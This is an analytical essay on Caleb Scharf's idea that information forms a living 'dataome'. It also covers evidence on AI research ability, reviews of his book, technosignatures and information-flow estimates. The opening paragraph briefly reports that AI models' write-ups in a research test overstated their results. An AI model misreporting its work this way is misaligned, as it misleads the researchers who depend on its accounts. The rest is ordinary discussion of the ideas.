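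AI systems do worse as the task gets closer to ordinary research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' write-ups also overstated the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

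Even in these tests, people chose the questions. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) has some evidence on how well models might choose them. On research tasks from Epoch's own work, models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A model that struggles to tell which findings matter will probably also have trouble deciding what to study next.

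Programs can already generate their own problems in a narrow setting. In 2019 Rui Wang and colleagues built POET, which generates obstacle courses for simulated walkers, trains the walkers to cross them, and alters the courses to make new ones. But the courses vary only in a few features, such as gaps and stumps, so POET eventually runs out of really new problems.

Solé and colleagues offer a deeper explanation of the gap. They argue that the goals of artificial agents come from outside, and that the agents adapt within the limits of particular tasks. Living things have to keep themselves going. The paper expresses this with a quantity V, which measures how far a system is from breaking down. If π is the rule by which the system chooses its actions, its expected viability over a period T is

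J(π) = E[∫₀ᵀ V dt]

and its agency is |∂J/∂π|, the degree to which a change in the rule would change J. An animal that chooses badly may starve, so its agency is high. Engineers can copy, pause or restart a program whatever it does, so its agency is low.

This may explain why animals never run out of problems, but it explains human curiosity less well. Riemann studied the distribution of prime numbers, though his survival did not depend on it. If people can choose good problems that have nothing to do with staying alive, a machine's low agency in this sense does not show that it can't do the same.

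The 2026 evidence therefore supports a weaker version of Scharf's premise. Machines can be original, but no one has shown that they can keep finding worthwhile questions without people. His prediction needs much stronger support, because mitochondria have kept their role for over a billion years, and humans would keep theirs for as long only if machines never learned to do it as efficiently. The gap in 2026 is weak evidence that they never will, especially since Scharf's judgement about machine originality held for less than five years.

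### Scharf's later work on computation and AI

Since moving to NASA, Scharf has put more weight on computation than on the dataome. In a paper, he and the artificial life researcher Olaf Witkowski define computation as physical processes that act on information held in states of matter, which covers both cells and computers. They propose looking for life in "computational zones", places with enough energy and suitable material for computation. The traditional habitable zone, where liquid water can exist, would be one example.

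The minimum energy for such processes comes from a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. Erasing one bit takes at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In Scientific American's *To Find Life in the Universe, Find the Computation*, Scharf reports that cells come within a factor of ten of the limit when they add an amino acid to a protein. Digital technology is nowhere near it. At the limit, erasing all of the 2.5 exabytes that he says people generate in a day would take only 0.06 joules, about enough to lift a small apple by six centimetres. The heavy energy use of today's dataome is thus mostly a matter of engineering, and physics leaves a great deal of room to reduce it.

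In the same paper, Scharf and Witkowski write that physical limits on speed, memory and energy may prevent a system from being open-ended, or endlessly discovering new solutions. They regard these limits as universal, applying to both biological and technological computation, so their argument gives no reason to think that brains can be open-ended but machines can't.

Scharf has also described the relationship between people and technology in milder terms. On the podcast he insisted that the dataome was more than an extended phenotype. But Scharf and Witkowski write that life's extended phenotypes "arguably include technology", and in *The Interplanetary Habitable Zone* Scharf (2026) says much the same of the technology that humans send into space. He has not withdrawn the stronger claim, and technology is only part of the dataome, but the arguments in these papers don't require a second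 living thing. In Scientific American he calls humans and their machines "already a blended system", which suggests one kind of life with two components.

Scharf's 2025 book, *The Giant Leap*, is about life spreading beyond Earth, which he calls the Dispersal. *Is Space the Place for Earth's Next Evolutionary Leap?*, a Scientific American interview about the book, does not mention AI by name, but in it Scharf says that people are learning to work with machines in "incredibly tight-knit ways". In February 2026, another interviewer asked him whether AI, rather than space, might be the next frontier in the evolution of life. Scharf replied that it could be both. He thought AI could help life overcome its biological limits by providing "our space-worthy avatars for many things". An avatar acts on someone's behalf, so here the machines extend human reach, whereas in the mitochondria comparison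 humans serve the machines.

In *Astrobiology in the Time of Artificial Intelligence*, his fullest recent account, Scharf (2026) gives AI some of the work he had reserved for people. He notes that scientists still have no agreed theory of how life arises and operates, and says that AI "might, just possibly, achieve what humans have not". He imagines training a model on everything from amino acids to whole populations. The model would form a compressed internal description of the data, which might capture relationships that nobody can measure directly. He thus treats learning correlations as a possible route to discovery, a more generous assessment than he gave on the podcast.

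He also expects spacecraft to do "open-ended" research without waiting for instructions from Earth. Software on the Mars rovers Curiosity and Perseverance already selects rocks to examine, but it uses criteria that scientists set in advance. A future system could choose its next measurements as results came in, and Scharf thinks it might even adopt new scientific goals. He presents this only as a possibility, but it is close to the ability he had said no artificial system possessed.

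The plan's obvious weakness is that all the training data would come from life on Earth. Scharf acknowledges that life elsewhere might use different molecules, and a model could learn the peculiarities of terrestrial biology instead of anything common to all life. He proposes that scientists study the trained models for "clues to the next scientific questions", so people would still help choose what to ask.

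## How reviewers received the book

Most reviewers liked *The Ascent of Information*, but they wrote little about whether its central claim is true. The early reviews came from trade magazines, which publish short reviews to help librarians and booksellers decide what to buy. Kirkus Reviews gave the book a starred review and called it "astute" and "provocative". Publishers Weekly also called the thesis provocative, and Booklist praised Scharf's history of information theory, which covers Alan Turing, John von Neumann and Claude Shannon.

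The publisher's page for the book lists a second starred review, from Library Journal, and quotes its description of the book as "a fascinating study of information and its types". In the full sentence, the reviewer first complains that the book "lacks a truly unifying argument, especially with regard to moral rights and wrongs". The complaint is odd, because the reviewer never mentions the dataome, the idea that connects the chapters. The reviewer treats the book as a survey of memes, Shakespeare, bitcoin and data corruption, and someone who read it that way might well find it disconnected.

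The criticism that the book lacks a moral is fairer. The bookseller Porchlight tried to supply one in its review, asking whether people can learn to treat information as a natural resource and a form of life, and keep it healthy for future generations. But Scharf argues that the dataome can thrive at our expense, so keeping it healthy may conflict with protecting future generations.

The publisher also quotes one sentence from *Science*, which praises Scharf for "masterfully weaving together" material from neuroscience, physics and other fields to investigate how the dataome has altered our lives. The reviewer could have written that without believing that the dataome is alive. As the *Library Journal* extract shows, a publisher's quotation may also leave out a reviewer's reservations.

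In a longer review on the website Big Think, the reviewer recommended the book as an introduction to the physics of information and particularly admired the chapters on biology. The reviewer disclosed having worked with Scharf on a project about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of alien civilizations. Some readers on Goodreads complained that Scharf covers too much in too little depth, although about two-thirds of the ratings there were four or five stars.

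David Meyer's December 2022 review for getAbstract, *Information as Energy*, calls Scharf's discussion "self-contradictory" in its first sentence. Meyer never identifies a contradiction. He probably means Scharf's way of arguing, since he later writes that the ideas "twist and double back" and that Scharf is unable or unwilling to provide a single answer. He doesn't seem to mind, and ends by praising the "elegant arguments". He does not discuss the inconsistencies in Scharf's account, such as whether junk data harms or benefits the dataome.

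Meyer's summary also has a problem with its energy figures. He writes that the dataome grew from 100 billion watts in the early 1800s to 17 trillion by 2000, but the second figure is close to the rate at which humanity uses energy for all purposes, including heating and transport. His figure for data centres, 47 billion watts, is less than 0.3 per cent of that 17 trillion.

### Reviewers on whether the dataome is alive

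Booklist's reviewer wrote that data "want to ensure their own propagation", which is closer to the publisher's language than to Scharf's. The publisher makes the boldest claim, calling information "in a very real sense, alive" and describing data as a lifeform with goals and needs. Scharf is more careful in Scientific American, where he writes that a dataome "may be much more like a living system" than an inert one.

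Publishers Weekly's reviewer reported that Scharf "builds a case" for data as an emerging life form, but did not assess his case. Meyer likewise described the dataome as living and evolving without examining the claim. Kirkus's reviewer left out the claim and presented the book as a revision of the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's idea that media are extensions of people. The reviewer did quote Scharf admitting that nobody really knows whether present-day biology can, or should, describe the dataome.

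The Occasional Informationist came closest to assessing the idea, treating the dataome's status as an open question and ending with Scharf's own warning about superficial similarities. Members of the public objected more directly in the comments under *Technosignatures* (2021), an article on the interstellar exploration website Centauri Dreams. One reader called the dataome a subset of the extended phenotype, and another said that selfish data were simply memes.

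### Earlier versions of the idea

Booklist's reviewer pointed out that the idea of outside devices as extensions of the mind "isn't new". Scharf acknowledges this in his opening chapter, where he credits the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if the owner relies on it as other people rely on memory. Their argument fits much of what Scharf says about external information, but it is hard to reconcile with symbiosis, because a notebook that is part of its owner's mind is not a separate partner.

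Before Scharf, the physicist Stephen Hawking also suggested that human evolution should include information stored outside the body, though he did not suggest that these records were alive. *Storage of Information and Its Implications for Human Development* quotes a lecture in which he argued that human DNA had not detectably changed in ten thousand years, while the knowledge people hand down had grown enormously. He overstated the contrast, since genes for digesting milk in adulthood spread during that period.

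The Occasional Informationist compares the dataome with two other ideas, the noosphere, which Scharf mentions in the book, and the infosphere. The noosphere is a layer of human thought that covers the Earth much as the biosphere does. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the philosopher Édouard Le Roy and the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky developed the idea in the 1920s. Teilhard expected human minds to converge on a final spiritual unity, which has no counterpart in Scharf's theory. Vernadsky's version is much closer to the dataome, because he saw the noosphere as a new stage in the planet's history, in which human thought and labour reshape the biosphere.

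The Occasional Informationist finds it surprising that Scharf does not mention the infosphere. The economist Kenneth Boulding used this word in 1970 for what people take in and pass on through conversation, books, broadcasts and lectures, together with what they observe for themselves. In 1999 the philosopher Luciano Floridi widened it to cover all informational entities and their properties, interactions and relations. Floridi's infosphere includes both paper and digital records, so it contains nearly everything in the dataome.

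Floridi and Scharf differ mainly in where they place people. Floridi counts them among the infosphere's inhabitants, as informational organisms or "inforgs", and his infosphere in its widest sense is all of reality. Scharf sets the dataome beside people, as a partner whose interests can conflict with theirs. This is the most original part of his theory but also the least supported. His attempt to add up the energy and materials that information requires is better supported, because people have to supply them whether the dataome is a partner or only an environment.

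Jacob and Pourdavood (2024) propose a similar theory in *Humanity as a planetary-scale organism*. They use Floridi's term and treat people, technology, culture and the economy as parts of one developing organism. Including people makes this organism self-sustaining, but humans then have no separate living thing to be in symbiosis with.

Jacob and Pourdavood also answer the objection that a planetary system has no offspring. They follow the biologist W. Ford Doolittle in treating persistence as evidence of selection, so a system could evolve by lasting instead of reproducing. This kind of selection still requires a population, and we know of only one planet with a technological civilization.

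### Dataomes on other worlds

According to The Occasional Informationist, the book suggests that many species across the universe may form dataomes, and that these could outlive their makers as "a kind of library of the life of a world". Scharf connects this to the search for technosignatures, which are signs of technology that can be observed from a distance, such as radio signals, industrial pollution or city lights. He argues in Scientific American that technosignatures are consequences of dataomes, just as biosignatures are consequences of genomes.

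Biosignatures include oxygen and methane from metabolism and the colours of photosynthetic pigments. Scharf says knowing the biology behind these signs helps astronomers judge how likely they are and distinguish them from other phenomena. He thinks studying our own dataome could do the same for technosignatures. For example, he links the rise in atmospheric carbon to the dataome's growth, and suggests that a similar conflict between a species and its data might explain another planet's atmosphere.

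Scharf also wants to explain technology without starting from intention. In the late nineteenth century, the astronomer Percival Lowell convinced himself that he saw canals on Mars and attributed them to a dying civilization moving water from the poles. Astronomers who look for megastructures also assume that someone meant to build them. If technology grows by a Darwinian process, its most visible effects may be unintended.

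Before he had read the book, Paul Gilster, who writes Centauri Dreams, asked whether the dataome could offer "anything predictive about what another species might do". He had trouble seeing how it provided tools beyond those astronomers already use, though he thought the comparison with living systems might be the key.

Astronomers already had some of what Scharf proposes. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), the report of a NASA workshop, describes technosignatures as analogous to biosignatures. *The Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches* (2019) gives criteria for ranking searches, including inevitability. A deliberate message scores badly on inevitability because it depends on the senders' motives, while waste heat scores well because any use of energy produces it. Astronomers can therefore search for heat without assuming anything about intention or needing a theory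 of dataomes.

Scharf's analogy with genomes has a further weakness. In 1965 the chemist James Lovelock proposed looking for life by detecting atmospheric gases that should not last long together, such as oxygen and methane. This method requires knowledge of chemistry but not of alien genes. Similarly, an astronomer looking for industrial pollution needs to know which gases factories emit, but it makes little difference whether data or people drive the industry.

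The suggestion that dataomes outlive their makers could lead to a more distinctive prediction. In its simplest form, the Drake equation for the number of detectable civilizations is

N = R × L

where R is the rate at which they arise and L is how long they stay detectable. If machines kept producing signals for ten times as long as their makers had done, L would be eleven times longer. Ten out of every eleven detectable civilizations would then consist only of machines. But the machines would have to maintain themselves, which ours can't do, and an unattended library would be invisible from another star.

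Scharf and Witkowski's paper on computational zones suggests a more specific target for astronomers. Large computing structures around stars, or built from smaller objects, might give off a cool, far-infrared glow. Because of Landauer's limit, a computer at 30 kelvin could in principle use a tenth as much energy per bit as one at 300 kelvin, about room temperature. Its heat radiation would peak at a wavelength of about 100 micrometres instead of 10. Scharf and Witkowski call such structures "entirely hypothetical". Their prediction comes from thermodynamics and doesn't depend on whether the dataome is alive.

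### Later scholarly use

Some scientists use "dataome" for unrelated things. *BioDataome* (Lakiotaki, Vorniotakis and colleagues, 2018) described a biomedical database seven months before Scharf's first essay on the dataome. The most developed use in Scharf's sense is in astrobiology, where Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, call the dataome a "parallel living system" and use it in a proposed solution to the Fermi paradox.

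Their argument starts with an equation for the growth of cities that the physicist Luís Bettencourt and colleagues published in 2007:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)Nᵝ − (R/E)N

Here N is the population, Y₀Nᵝ is the total resources it uses, R is the amount needed to maintain one person and E is the amount needed to add another. If β is greater than 1, resource use rises faster than population, and N approaches infinity in a finite time. A city can avoid running out of resources only through an innovation that restarts the process. The time until the next crisis is roughly proportional to 1/Nᵝ⁻¹, so innovations have to come faster as the city grows. With β at 1.2, a value found for some features of modern cities, a hundredfold increase in N cuts the interval to about 40 per cent of its former length.

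Wong and Bartlett suggest that the dataome may be connecting the whole world into a single city of this kind. Eventually crises would arrive faster than innovations, and the civilization would collapse unless it had already chosen stability over growth. Either way, it would stop expanding, which would explain why we see no galactic empires. Civilizations close to collapse might be the easiest to detect, because they would be changing their planets fastest.

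This is the kind of prediction Gilster asked for, but it relies more on the growth equation than on Scharf's idea. The dataome's role is to connect people, so "the internet" would work equally well in the argument. The equation also may not apply to the whole world, since global population growth has slowed since the 1960s. Wong and Bartlett acknowledge they have no evidence for the hypothesis yet. They also imagine people becoming absorbed in virtual worlds and serving a dataome that can persist without endless growth. Such a civilization might be hard to detect, so knowing that a planet had a dataome would not tell astronomers whether to expect a strong signal.

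Wong used the term again in *Cells as the first data scientists* (Wong and Prabhu, 2023), but only in passing, as something that life has produced. The paper's main argument is more relevant to Scharf. Wong and Prabhu propose that living things acquire information, select what is useful, preserve it, correct errors in it and manage its use. Minerals also record their surroundings, but they neither correct the record nor use it to gather more information, so Wong and Prabhu call them "geological flash drives". By that standard, a computer flash drive isn't alive either. A data centre comes closer to meeting the standard because its software corrects errors and manages files, but people still decide what most of the information is for.

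The Occasional Informationist repeats the claim that human information processing is becoming comparable with that of all other life, and Meyer repeats a version of it, that the dataome will soon overtake organic chemistry. Later estimates by Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, cast doubt on this claim. Their paper cites Scharf's book but uses the older word "technosphere".

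Lingam and colleagues estimate that microbes exchange about 1.7 × 10²⁴ bits of information per second, roughly a billion times the rate of internet traffic in 2022. They multiply the number of cells in biofilms (7 × 10²⁹) by the number of neighbours each can signal to (6), the fraction of cells signalling at any moment (0.004) and the rate for each pair (10⁻⁴ bits per second). The gap between life and technology may be wider for processing information than for transmitting it. They cite an optimistic estimate of 10³⁹ bits per second for the biosphere and a forecast of 10²³ operations per second for all the world's computers in 2030, though the two units are not equivalent.

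If internet traffic keeps growing at 26 per cent a year, it will overtake the microbes' signals in about 2113, which gives the 90-year estimate that Scharf and Witkowski cite. The fraction of cells signalling and the rate for each pair are poorly known, but a tenfold error in either would move the date by only about ten years. Halving the growth rate to 13 per cent would have a much larger effect, delaying the crossover until about 2200.
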